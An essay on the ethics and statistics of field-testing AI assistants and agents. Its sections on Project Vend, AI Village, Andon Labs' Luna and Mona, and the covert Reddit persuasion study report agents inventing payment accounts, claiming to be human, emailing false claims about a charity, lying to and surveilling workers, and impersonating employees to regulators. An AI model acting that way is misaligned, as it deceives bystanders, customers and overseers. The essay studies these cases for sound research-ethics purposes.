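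Recruiting people for this study was very difficult. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, 17,095 of whom installed the extension. Only 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or over $42 for each of these participants, and for a few weeks the researchers nearly used up the supply of participants from US market research firms. Many people removed the extension immediately, perhaps because they were confused about when they would be paid. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones.

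The three studies also lost different shares of their participants:

| Study | How people joined | Length of treatment | Share who completed a later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Invitation in the Facebook feed | 3 months | 83% of 28,296 eligible participants |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Survey panels, then an extension | 7 days | 76% of 1,662 who qualified |
| Stray and colleagues | Mostly market research firms, then an extension | Up to about 4 months before the last survey | 53% of 9,386 who kept the extension for a week |

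The company's own invitation worked best, probably because people had nothing to install. Dropout is most harmful when the treatment causes it. If one version of an assistant drives away the people it annoys, results from the remaining users will make it look better than it is. Stray and colleagues found no sign of this, since the treatment and control groups completed surveys at similar rates.

### When the platform changes the comparison

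Consent doesn't guarantee a stable comparison. In another of the 2020 experiments, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some consenting users got a feed with the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithm. The algorithmic feed had a 40.9 percent lower share of untrustworthy content.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group's algorithm was not the usual one. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent around that time.

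If the emergency changes reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 percent, the usual algorithm would have cut such content by only roughly 22 percent relative to the newest-first feed, instead of 41 percent. Suppose the newest-first feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content and the algorithmic feed had 59. Without the emergency changes, the algorithmic feed would have had 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 units.

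The size of the true correction is uncertain. The drop began around election day, so it affected only about the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. But a surge of election misinformation at the time could have hidden part of the drop.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment, because random assignment still made the comparison fair for those three months. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, since the paper did not report the emergency changes, and readers could easily assume the results applied to Facebook's normal algorithm.

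Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better, though they don't show that Meta did this. An AI company can avoid the problem by keeping both versions of its assistant fixed during a test, or at least by publishing the date and nature of every change. These precautions matter because assistants can change quickly, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

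### Asking once, asking the community, or telling people afterwards

With standing consent, people agree once to a series of experiments. The six-month study by Stray and colleagues came close to this, because one agreement covered the whole period and three of the five alternative rankings started later than the others. People may have stopped thinking about the study by the time something changes. But a person who agreed to a reordered feed has not necessarily agreed to an experiment on their vote, so the agreement should name any sensitive subjects and have an end date.

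Open networks such as Bluesky suit standing consent because researchers could tell everyone who subscribes to their feed that its ranking will sometimes vary. Condom-Tibau and colleagues cite early experiments on open platforms with alternative feeds during major political events and modified apps meant to reduce emotional manipulation.

Notice with opt-out includes users in a study unless they decline. Mozilla, for example, runs studies in its Firefox browser unless users turn them off in the settings. Most people never change a default, so the participants remain fairly typical of all users. But this also means that a user who stays in has not really agreed to anything, and many will never have seen the notice. Opt-out is probably good enough for testing a menu but not political advice.

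With community approval, researchers ask a group's representatives for consent instead of asking each member. CivilServant, a project founded by J. Nathan Matias, helps online communities run their own experiments. In one, the moderators of Reddit's science forum, r/science, used software to post the forum's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Across 2,190 discussions, posting the rules made newcomers about 8 percentage points more likely to comply and increased their participation by about 70 percent.

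Readers of r/science saw an ordinary message from their moderators, so the setting stayed realistic, and the moderators, who were responsible for the forum, wanted to know the result. But moderators don't always want what members want, and members usually haven't elected them. An AI assistant's users have no moderators. A company could instead pay a few dozen randomly chosen users to study a proposed test and decide whether it should go ahead. Their approval would not be consent from everyone else, but they might be in the test themselves.

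If researchers obtain a waiver of consent, as they did for the 2010 voting experiment, a review board decides on the participants' behalf. Debriefing lets people complain and perhaps withdraw their data, but by then they can no longer refuse the treatment. It may also restrain researchers, who know they will have to explain themselves to everyone involved.

### Whether asking would have ruined the result

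Researchers who don't ask for consent often argue that asking would have spoiled the experiment. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) studied whether criminals could spread malicious software by faking its popularity. From 622 new software packages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they chose 100 and had acquaintances give them "stars", the site's version of likes. They bought 50 more stars for each of 25 packages. In a second experiment, they used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times and inflate the public download counts. Neither experiment detectably increased downloads by other people.

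Shen and Sood write that "full prior consent would destroy ecological validity". This is plausible for the programmers choosing packages, because stars they knew to be fake would not have impressed them. But the package owners were also part of the experiment. The researchers could have invited them to a study in which some packages would get extra stars, then added stars to a random half of the packages whose owners agreed. The programmers would have seen the same thing.

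The experiment may also have affected the package owners. Shortly after the treatment began, 37 of the 522 untreated packages were no longer public on GitHub, compared with 3 of the 100 treated ones. Shen and Sood suggest that the stars may have encouraged owners to keep their projects online. The difference could be chance, since there were so few cases, but if they are right, the experiment misled owners about how much others valued their work.

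The paper also suggests several less deceptive alternatives. Owners and users could join a registry of people willing to be in experiments. Researchers could publish harmless packages of their own with different star counts, or ask programmers to choose between imaginary packages. They could also test AI coding agents, which increasingly choose packages with little human oversight. Some of these would be less realistic, but they gave researchers options between a secret experiment and no experiment.

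The secret experiments were also not fully realistic. Shen and Sood kept the fake signals small to avoid misleading too many people, so their results don't show what a criminal's larger campaign would do. Download counts also vary so much that the second experiment could reliably detect only a rise of about 83 percent or more in average downloads, though it could detect much smaller changes in downloads of the typical package.

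It helps to specify who must be unaware of what. In the ballot-measure example, users can know that they are in a study, as long as they don't know that the company is comparing answers about this particular measure.

### How refusals distort an estimate

Suppose 10,000 users ask the assistant about the ballot measure, and the company invites all of them to join a study. The effect in the table is how many votes in every 100 the assistant's answer changes.

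| Users who ask | Number | Effect | Accept the invitation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, trust the assistant | 2,000 | 8 | 40% | 800 |
| Undecided, distrust the assistant | 2,000 | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Already decided | 6,000 | 0 | 10% | 600 |

The average effect on all 10,000 users is 2 votes in every 100. Among the 1,600 volunteers, it is 4.25, so even a perfectly run experiment would overstate the effect more than twofold. In general:

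error = share who refuse × (effect on volunteers − effect on refusers)

Here 84 percent refuse, and the average effect on them is about 1.57, so the error is 0.84 × (4.25 − 1.57), or 2.25.

Weighting can correct part of this. If the company knows that 40 percent of the users who ask are undecided, it can reduce the weight of undecided volunteers, who make up 62.5 percent of the sample, to match. The average effect on undecided volunteers is 6.8, so the weighted estimate is 0.4 × 6.8, or about 2.7. This is much better than the unweighted 4.25 but still too high, because undecided volunteers trust the assistant more than undecided users who refused do. The company could correct for trust only if it had also measured it among users who refused.

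Weighting also makes the result noisier, since some volunteers count for more than others. In this example, 1,600 weighted volunteers give about as precise a result as 1,300 unweighted ones. If no distrustful users had joined, weighting could not have shown how the assistant affects them.

The volunteers in the 2020 echo-chamber experiment used Facebook more than other users and saw more like-minded content. Nyhan and colleagues weighted their results to match the eligible population, and the weighted and unweighted estimates were very similar. They also tested whether the treatment affected some kinds of people differently, and none of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests. Using volunteers does not bias the estimated effect if the treatment affects everyone equally, so these results are reassuring, although people may have differed in ways the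 researchers did not measure.

A company can learn a little about people who refuse to join by randomly varying the reward it offers for joining. If people who join only for $20 respond less to the treatment than people who join for nothing, those who refuse even $20 probably respond less still, though this is a guess because they never join the experiment.

Awareness of being studied causes a different error, which weighting can't fix. This error affects the treatment and control groups alike, so it often cancels out when researchers compare them, unless the awareness changes how people respond to the treatment itself.

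### People who never agreed

A participant's consent does not cover other people the study affects. The browser extension used by Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw in their feeds. Participants contributed only 1.2 million of their own, so other people must have written nearly all of the recorded material. The researchers also asked participants whether they shared their computer, since another person using the same browser could have seen the altered feed.

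An experiment can affect participants' contacts as well as collect data about them. When Piccardi and colleagues copied hostile posts into other feeds, the people who wrote those posts gained readers without knowing it. In the echo-chamber experiment, Facebook moved some friends' posts down in participants' feeds, so those friends lost part of their audience. The effect on each person was probably very small, but neither group could choose whether to be involved.

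Conversations with an assistant can contain more sensitive material. A user who asks about a ballot measure may paste in a friend's message or describe how a spouse plans to vote, and the user can't consent for the friend or spouse to researchers reading this information. A company can mostly avoid this problem by giving researchers only the survey answers and a record of which version of the assistant each user received.

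Consent is harder to get when an experiment could affect votes, because the result of an election applies to everyone and asking every voter is impossible. The company could show both versions of the answer to election officials and the campaigns on each side, and invite corrections. It should not give the campaigns a veto, because a side that expected to lose votes from accurate information would have a reason to use it.

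### A design for the ballot measure

Two studies have already tested chatbots around real votes with participants' consent. In October 2024, *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) recruited 1,463 Californians through Prolific and assigned each person one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half received the official voter guide, and half received a chatbot that used the guide to answer questions. The chatbot group did 18 percent better on detailed questions, but a week later, without either tool, the two groups did equally well.

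After the election, Ash and colleagues asked people how they had voted and found no clear effect on turnout or on the share who voted yes. The study could have missed a modest effect. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a study with about 730 people per group could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, even if nobody dropped out.

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some received AI-written warnings about false claims of election fraud, either in a chatbot conversation or as an article, and others received material on unrelated election topics. Everyone then read real articles that made such claims. The warnings reduced belief in the rumors, and the effect persisted among the 4,385 people who answered again the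 week after the election. The article worked about as well as the chatbot.

These studies show that researchers can get people's consent and still study them during a real election. In both, however, the researchers started the conversation instead of waiting for people to ask.

The company's best choice is probably standing consent with some details withheld. About three months before the vote, it would use the app to invite users to join a six-month research program. It would tell them that it may vary the assistant's answers on several subjects, including politics, that every version will be accurate, and that it will later ask about their opinions and votes. It would not mention the ballot measure. When a volunteer asked about the measure, the software would randomly give either the usual answer or a link to the official voter guide. After the election, the company would ask volunteers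 how they had voted and then explain the comparison.

The main difficulty is getting enough participants. In the earlier example, 3 million people vote and half of them use the assistant. If 10 percent of these users join, 5 percent of the volunteers ask about the measure, and half of those answer the final survey, the company gets 3,750 answers, or 1,875 per group. It could then reliably detect a change of about 4.6 votes in every 100 but would probably miss a change of 2.

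A secret test would do better, but by less than the company might expect. Although it would include all 75,000 users who ask, the company would still have to survey them about their votes. If 10 percent answered questions from a study they had never joined, the company would have 7,500 answers, and the smallest change it could reliably detect would be 3.2 votes in every 100. The people who answered would also have selected themselves, at the end of the experiment instead of the beginning. This is worse in one respect, because the version of the assistant they received could influence who answered.

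The company can make the consented design more precise by asking volunteers when they join how they intend to vote on the measure, hiding that question among others. If their answers predicted half of the variation in final votes, the smallest detectable change would fall from 4.6 to 3.2. Running the same test on similar measures in four states of this size would halve that to 1.6.

Because the study requires consent, the company cannot get a precise answer about any one measure in any one state, only an average over several. It also cannot get a reliable estimate for users who distrust the company, since they are the least likely to join. Some volunteers will remember the word "politics" in the invitation and read the assistant's answers more skeptically than they otherwise would, so the study may understate the effect on everyone else.

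## Estimating and limiting harm, including harm to bystanders of AI agents

Consent lets people decide whether to accept a risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Anyone planning a field test also has to estimate whom it could harm, set a limit on that harm, and decide in advance when to stop. This is hardest with AI agents, which may write to people who aren't participants in the test.

### Whom a test can harm

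- Participants may end up sadder, worse informed or poorer.
- A vulnerable minority may suffer much more than other participants. A cold reply from an AI companion might only annoy most people but badly hurt someone who is already depressed.
- Participants' contacts may hear a false claim from a participant and believe it.
- A community can lose time and trust. Members of a forum that has had covert AI participants may stop assuming that they are arguing with people.
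- The public has to live with an election result that a test helped to change.
- Later researchers may find that people who felt deceived by one study refuse to join another.

A single experiment can affect several of these groups. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2021, University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to expose weaknesses in how they review contributions. The researchers hadn't told the maintainers. If the reviewers had missed the flaws, Linux users would have borne the risk. The case led to calls for new ethics boards in computer science.

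Studies can also harm people who consented to take part. Researchers often ask people whether they believe conspiracy theories. Sen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which answering 18 such questions increased conspiracy beliefs by 3 percent. The increase mostly disappeared when the survey let people choose between the theory and another explanation, so wording questions this way could prevent most of the harm.

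### Why a tiny average effect is no proof of safety

The largest effects in Facebook's emotion experiment had a Cohen's d of about 0.02. Suppose this was a shift in people's moods and not only in their choice of words, which is a large assumption. Suppose also that moods follow a normal distribution and that the treatment lowered everyone's mood by 0.02 standard deviations. The share of people more than two standard deviations below the original average would then rise from 2.28 to 2.39 percent. In a group of 155,000, that is about 170 more people with very low moods.

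Each of these 170 people was already close to the threshold, and the treatment moved them only slightly, so they should not be counted as badly hurt. The more serious possibility is that the same average could come from large effects on a few people. If 98 percent of users were unaffected and 2 percent fell by one standard deviation, the average fall would still be 0.02 standard deviations.

| Who is affected | Number affected | Fall in mood (standard deviations) | Additional people with very low moods |
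|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 155,000 | 0.02 | 170 |
| 2 percent, with typical moods | 3,100 | 1 | 420 |
| 2 percent, whose moods were already one standard deviation below average | 3,100 | 1 | 1,060 |

A company that looks only at the average can't tell these cases apart. It could compare the share of people with very low moods in each group. Reliably detecting the increase would take about 290,000 people per group for the first row, 50,000 for the second and 9,000 for the third, by the sample-size formula used for turnout. If 155,000 people per group saw a mood question and one in ten answered it, the company would probably detect only the increase in the third row. The people who felt worst might also be the least likely to answer.

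### Precautions before, during and after a test

Suppose the developer of an AI companion wants to test a warmer version. It can start by excluding minors and people whose recent conversations suggest a crisis. This protects them during the test, but the results then don't show whether the new version is safe for them. If the developer later launches it for everyone, the excluded people will face the risk then. Finding these people also requires scanning private conversations. Sen and colleagues add that vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances, so a fixed list of vulnerable groups will miss some people.

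A small first stage catches common faults but not rare ones. If 1,000 people try the new version and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, a test on 155,000 people would seriously harm about 465 of them.

The developer can also cap each person's exposure, for example at two weeks. A cap is useful even when nobody knows what the harm might be, but it prevents the test from detecting effects that take months to appear, such as dependence.

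The developer should choose its measures of harm before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that hopes to launch the new version can explain away any bad result. OpenAI's launch tests for the flattering version of GPT-4o did not measure flattery. For an AI companion, suitable measures might be low mood, time spent with other people, and messages that mention self-harm.

Somebody outside the product team, whose pay does not depend on the launch, should watch these measures and have the power to end the test. Medical trials often give this job to an independent committee, which sees the results for each group while the researchers running the trial do not.

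If the test spread false claims, the developer has to correct them as well as debrief the participants. The correction should arrive before people act on the claims and should state the correct facts, since people told only that something was false may still not know what is true. The developer should also contact both groups again some months later. A follow-up of the treated group alone would be hard to interpret, because people's moods also change for other reasons. Sen and colleagues note that there are too few long-term studies of such research to show its lasting effects.

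### A stopping rule for repeated checks

A monitor who checks the results often will sometimes see a difference that is due to chance. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a single check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks have about a 14 percent chance of at least one. The figure would be 23 percent if the checks were independent, but they overlap because each includes all the earlier data.

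A simple correction, devised by the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses one stricter threshold at every check. For five evenly spaced checks, 2.41 standard errors keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. In the companion test, suppose each group eventually has 10,000 people who answer a mood question, and about 10 percent normally report a low mood. The monitor would stop the test if the gap between the groups exceeded these limits:

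| Answers per group | Limit without correction (percentage points) | Pocock's limit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 4,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 8,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If 480 of the first 4,000 people with the warmer version reported a low mood, compared with 400 of 4,000 with the usual one, the gap would be 2 percentage points and the test would end.

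The stricter limit also makes the monitor slower to detect real harm. If a false alarm would only lead to an abandoned test, the developer could reasonably accept more false alarms. Allowing a 10 percent chance of a false alarm lowers Pocock's threshold from 2.41 to 2.12. For a grave event, such as a user attempting suicide after a conversation with the companion, the monitor should pause the test immediately and investigate, without waiting for a statistical difference.

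### Should such tests follow the rules for deliberate infection?

In a medical challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues use the term "social challenge study" for research that deliberately exposes people or groups to risks such as deception, loss of privacy or disruption. Their examples include some misinformation surveys, experiments with social media bots, and "honeypots", which are computer systems set up to attract hackers so researchers can watch them.

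The comparison draws attention to dose and containment. Doctors use the smallest dose of a pathogen that will work, keep treatment ready, and stop the infection from spreading. An online researcher could similarly limit how many false messages people see and how upsetting they are, and try to keep participants from passing them on. If the researchers can't obtain consent, Sen and colleagues want them to do the following:

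- justify the deception and anonymity to an oversight board;
- show that no less harmful method would work;
- keep the exposure as limited as possible;
- debrief people and let them withdraw their data when possible;
- seek approval from the platform or the community's moderators;
- be open about the study's methods and limits.

Sen and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A clinic can screen its volunteers and isolate them, but platform users are often anonymous, and a false claim can keep spreading after the study ends. Nobody has worked out what makes an online participant "healthy" enough to take part, or how harm increases with dose. Many review boards also lack the technical knowledge to judge such studies. Social scientists have long debated deception and psychological stress, so Sen and colleagues present the medical rules as a supplement to existing ethics.

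Their rule about alternatives is probably too weak. They concede that some alternative to a live online experiment almost always exists, so they ask whether it could match the experiment's validity, scale and realism. A live experiment will usually be more realistic, so most field tests could pass. It would be better to ask whether the added realism could change a decision.

The analogy with challenge trials also has a more basic problem. Those trials are acceptable largely because volunteers knowingly agree to be infected and doctors can usually treat the disease. People in a secret online experiment haven't agreed to take part, and the researchers may be unable to find those who need help. Sen and colleagues would sometimes allow research without consent if the public interest justified it and an ethics committee reviewed it. Few people would accept that argument for secretly infecting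 someone, so the medical comparison is a better argument against covert tests than for them.

### Testing agents on colleagues

An agent can be tested with real customers without involving strangers. In early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The customers in this trial, called Project Vend, were Anthropic employees. The agent's tool for emailing wholesalers couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

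These limits turned out to be useful. For a while the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also spent part of 31 March and 1 April claiming to be a person, and promised to wear a blue blazer and red tie while delivering products. The employees were baffled but knew they were dealing with an AI, whereas members of the public might have sent money to a stranger's account.

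Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the organizers used newer models and made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent still could not pay for anything without a human. It ran the shop better, but it nearly agreed to a contract for future onion deliveries that a 1958 US law forbids. It also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Other employees pointed out both mistakes. The organizers later let Wall Street Journal reporters, outsiders who knew what they were testing, try to fool the agent.

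By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that staff could still read almost every exchange with a customer. Other AI models monitored for obvious misbehavior in real time, and longer records were analyzed later for problems that short extracts would not show. Human reviewers also blocked an email to a bystander, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A customer who pretended to have a million dollars had asked one agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote to the university about licensing them.

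Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that applied a similar idea to negotiation. In December 2025, 69 employees volunteered to let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees. The researchers also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four versions, they secretly gave each person a 50 percent chance of being represented by a weaker model.

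People represented by the weaker model got worse deals. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. But participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a 1-to-7 scale where 4 meant fair. A company that waited for complaints would have missed this disadvantage, so companies need measures of harm that don't depend on people noticing it.

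The secret comparison did not harm the volunteers, because they exchanged goods only under the deals from the version in which everyone had the stronger model. An agent that haggles over second-hand furniture could be tested this way before it writes to strangers. But the volunteers all worked for an AI company and had agreed to let an AI bargain for them, so the trial shows little about how an ordinary seller would react.

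### The AI Village emails

AI Village gave its agents much more freedom. The nonprofit Sage, which runs the project, gave them computers and email accounts, set them open-ended goals, and published what they did. Sage wanted to see how well agents handle real tasks, such as running an online store. The people the agents contacted had not chosen to take part.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false statements, to charities and game journalists within two weeks in 2025. The charity Heifer International had twice turned down the agents' tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world. Luck limited the harm, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses and only a few dozen emails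 reached anyone. A charity that believed the emails might have recommended a poorly tested tool to people in poverty.

For Christmas week, the organizers asked the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as possible and to get confirmation that people appreciated each one. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, mostly to software developers and educators. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts but had only one confirmed positive response. They carefully verified that each email had gone out, which was much easier than finding out whether the recipients wanted it.

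*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) traces how one of these emails reached Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The agent found his address in the record of a code change on GitHub, using a method that can reveal addresses people have hidden on their profiles. Pike was furious, and Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, replied "Stop" to the email he received.

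The email to Pike was unwelcome even though it stated that it came from an AI system and named AI Village. It listed the model, Claude Opus 4.5, as its sender, and some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project.

On 26 December the organizers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and then to stop commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said they probably should have made the change during the earlier email campaign to charities, though he thought the emails had wasted very little time. He is probably right about the total, since 300 emails at a minute each take five hours. But here again a few people reacted strongly even though the average harm was small, and the organizers couldn't have known beforehand who those people would be.

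Willison argued that a human should decide whether to contact a stranger. He first thought the organizers should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of relying on an instruction, but then realized that an agent with a web browser could register a new account elsewhere. Organizers therefore need both a technical barrier and someone to check what the agents do.

### Agents as employers and customers

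In 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of businesses open to the public. At its shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so a mistake by the agent can't leave them without wages. These terms don't protect them from every other harm. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Luna lied about what it had done and surveilled employees.

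Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona submitted a sketch of a street it had never seen when it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. The police sent the application back. Mona also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it wanted to cancel or change mistaken orders. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

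Willison objects that the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment. The objection is weaker for occasional mistakes, because human café owners also submit bad sketches and change their orders, and a supplier can charge for the trouble or refuse the customer. It still stands if an agent makes such mistakes far more often than a person would. It also applies fully to the impersonation, because the employees could have had to answer for statements they never made.

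### Rules for contact with strangers

An agent's first message should say that it comes from an AI and is part of a test, and name the organization responsible. A post by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI Village agent raising money for Doctors Without Borders, comes close. It appeared under an account labeled as a bot, named AI Digest as the operator, and called the campaign an experiment. Readers could also ignore it more easily than a personal email. Disclosure may make the test less realistic by changing how people respond. But the EU already requires AI systems to be identifiable in most conversations, so a company that plans to operate there needs to know how people treat an agent they know is an AI.

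Limits on contact should depend on what people have invited. Someone who advertises a sofa expects offers, but a programmer whose email address appears in a code record doesn't expect thank-you notes. The furniture agent could send each seller one message, write again only if the seller replies, and contact no more than 50 sellers in its first week. A human should approve any message to someone who hasn't invited contact, and any message that makes a commitment or a claim about a third party. Reviewing 300 emails at two minutes each would take ten hours, which is manageable for an organizer.

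Agents can also settle more among themselves before they involve a person. In a trial described in Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, participants' agents negotiated possible matches with one another before a connection reached the participants.

People also need to be able to complain to a human who has the authority to pause the agent. In AI Village, one developer's complaint reached an inbox that an agent was reading, and he had to ask that agent to pass it on to the other agents. Complaints should go to a named person who answers within a day, and the agent should contact nobody new until that person has dealt with the complaint. That person has to be available. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to handle refunds at one vending machine, the agent in charge could do little except write increasingly frantic notes about a payment crisis.

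To repair harm, an organizer needs a complete log of whom the agent contacted and what it told them. With such a log, the organizer could write to every charity that received the false claim about Heifer. The organizer should also pay for costs the agent caused, such as a supplier's canceled order, and correct any false statement the agent made in an employee's name.

### A harm budget for the ballot measure

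In the ballot-measure design with consent, 7,500 volunteers ask about the measure in a state where 3 million people vote. Without the test, all the volunteers would have received the assistant's usual answer, so the test can affect the election only through those who get the link to the voter guide instead.

The company learns how people voted only after the election, when it is too late to stop the test, so it has to limit the effect on votes beforehand. Suppose it decides that the test may change the margin between yes and no by at most 300 votes, or 0.01 percent of the total. A person who switches from yes to no changes the margin by two, so at most 150 people can switch. If the choice of answer changed as many as 12 votes in every 100, the top of the range used earlier, the company could give the link to 1,250 people. With the more likely effect of 2 in every 100, 25 of them would switch.

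Under this budget, the test is unlikely to change the election result, but it could. If every margin from a 10-point loss to a 10-point win were equally likely, a shift of 300 votes would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing the winner. The company should cancel the test if late polls show an exceptionally close race.

The cap also reduces precision because it makes the groups unequal. If half of the volunteers answer the final survey, the company can compare 625 people who got the link with 3,125 who got the usual answer. Across four states, and with the question about voting intentions asked at the start, the smallest effect it could reliably detect rises from 1.6 to 2.2 votes in 100. The company would need about seven states to get back to 1.6.

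The company can measure misunderstandings during the test, unlike votes. It could ask a random half of each group what a yes vote would do, and immediately correct anyone who gets it wrong. The correction may slightly change how these people vote, but leaving them misinformed to protect the data would be much worse. An independent monitor would check the answers five times and use Pocock's rule to decide whether to stop the test. If about 10 percent of people normally get the question wrong, the monitor would stop the test when the gap between the groups exceeded 7 percentage points at the first check or 3 at the last.

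If one version raised the share of wrong answers from 10 to 15 percent among the people who got the link, the rule would have about a one in four chance of stopping the test at the first check and roughly a nine in ten chance of stopping it by the last check. The monitor should act on some errors without waiting for statistical evidence. If the assistant gives even one volunteer the wrong voting deadline, the monitor should pause the test, and the company should send the correct date that day to everyone who might have seen the error.

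## Judging a finished test: the covert AI experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments in r/ChangeMyView and counted how often they changed people's minds. They reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human users. The AI comments probably won people over more often than the average human comment, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The researchers broke the forum's rules, deceived its members and did not follow their ethics committee's advice.

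### What the researchers did

r/ChangeMyView has almost 4 million members. If a reply changes the view of the person who posted an opinion, even partly, that person awards it a "delta". The researchers counted a success whenever an AI comment received one.

Their anonymous draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, covers 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

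- **Generic:** AI models saw only the post.
- **Personalized:** The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** A version of GPT-4o, trained on comments that had won deltas in the past, wrote the replies.

The models wrote 16 replies to each post, an AI judge picked the best one, and an account that looked human posted it. The researchers then excluded every post that had since been deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061.

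| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95 percent interval | Share if no deleted post produced a delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 7.6% |
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 8.1% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 4.1% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% | Unknown |

### The missing posts

Losing more than half of the posts is not suspicious in itself. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users deleted roughly half of their submissions to three Reddit forums on sensitive topics. But many of the r/ChangeMyView posts probably disappeared after the AI had replied, so the deletions could be related to the result. People may be more likely to delete a discussion if they found the replies annoying than if they had just thanked someone for a good argument. The surviving posts would then exaggerate how persuasive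 the AI was.

The last column of the table shows the worst case, in which none of the 583 deleted posts produced a delta. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 159 surviving posts, and the AI won about 27, 29 and 14 deltas, or 70 in total. Its worst-case success rate over all 1,061 posts would then be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6 percent.

This is still more than twice the human rate of 2.7 percent, but the researchers did not say whether the human figure includes comments on deleted posts. If it doesn't, deletions may have inflated both figures, and the ratio between them could be about right.

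The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in a year. The personalized replies ranked in the 99th percentile of these users, and in the 98th percentile of "experts", who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The community-aligned replies, with a success rate of 9 percent, reached only the 75th percentile of experts. With a success rate of 6.6 percent, the AI would rank below that, at the level of a good regular commenter.

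### Why other reports give higher numbers

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700 AI comments, and The Decoder gave the exact number as 1,783. The researchers claimed 137 deltas in a statement quoted by 404 Media, which is 7.7 percent of the 1,783 comments and 67 more than the surviving posts account for.

Some of those 67 may have come from deleted posts. If all of them did, the success rate over the 1,061 posts was 137 ÷ 1,061, or 12.9 percent. The true rate was therefore probably between 6.6 and 12.9 percent, if the researchers' total is complete.

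Most of the extra comments seem to have been on posts the draft does not cover. After the scandal, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, counted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so the AI accounts hardly ever commented twice in the same discussion. The draft covers 1,061 discussions, so it leaves out at least 454 of these.

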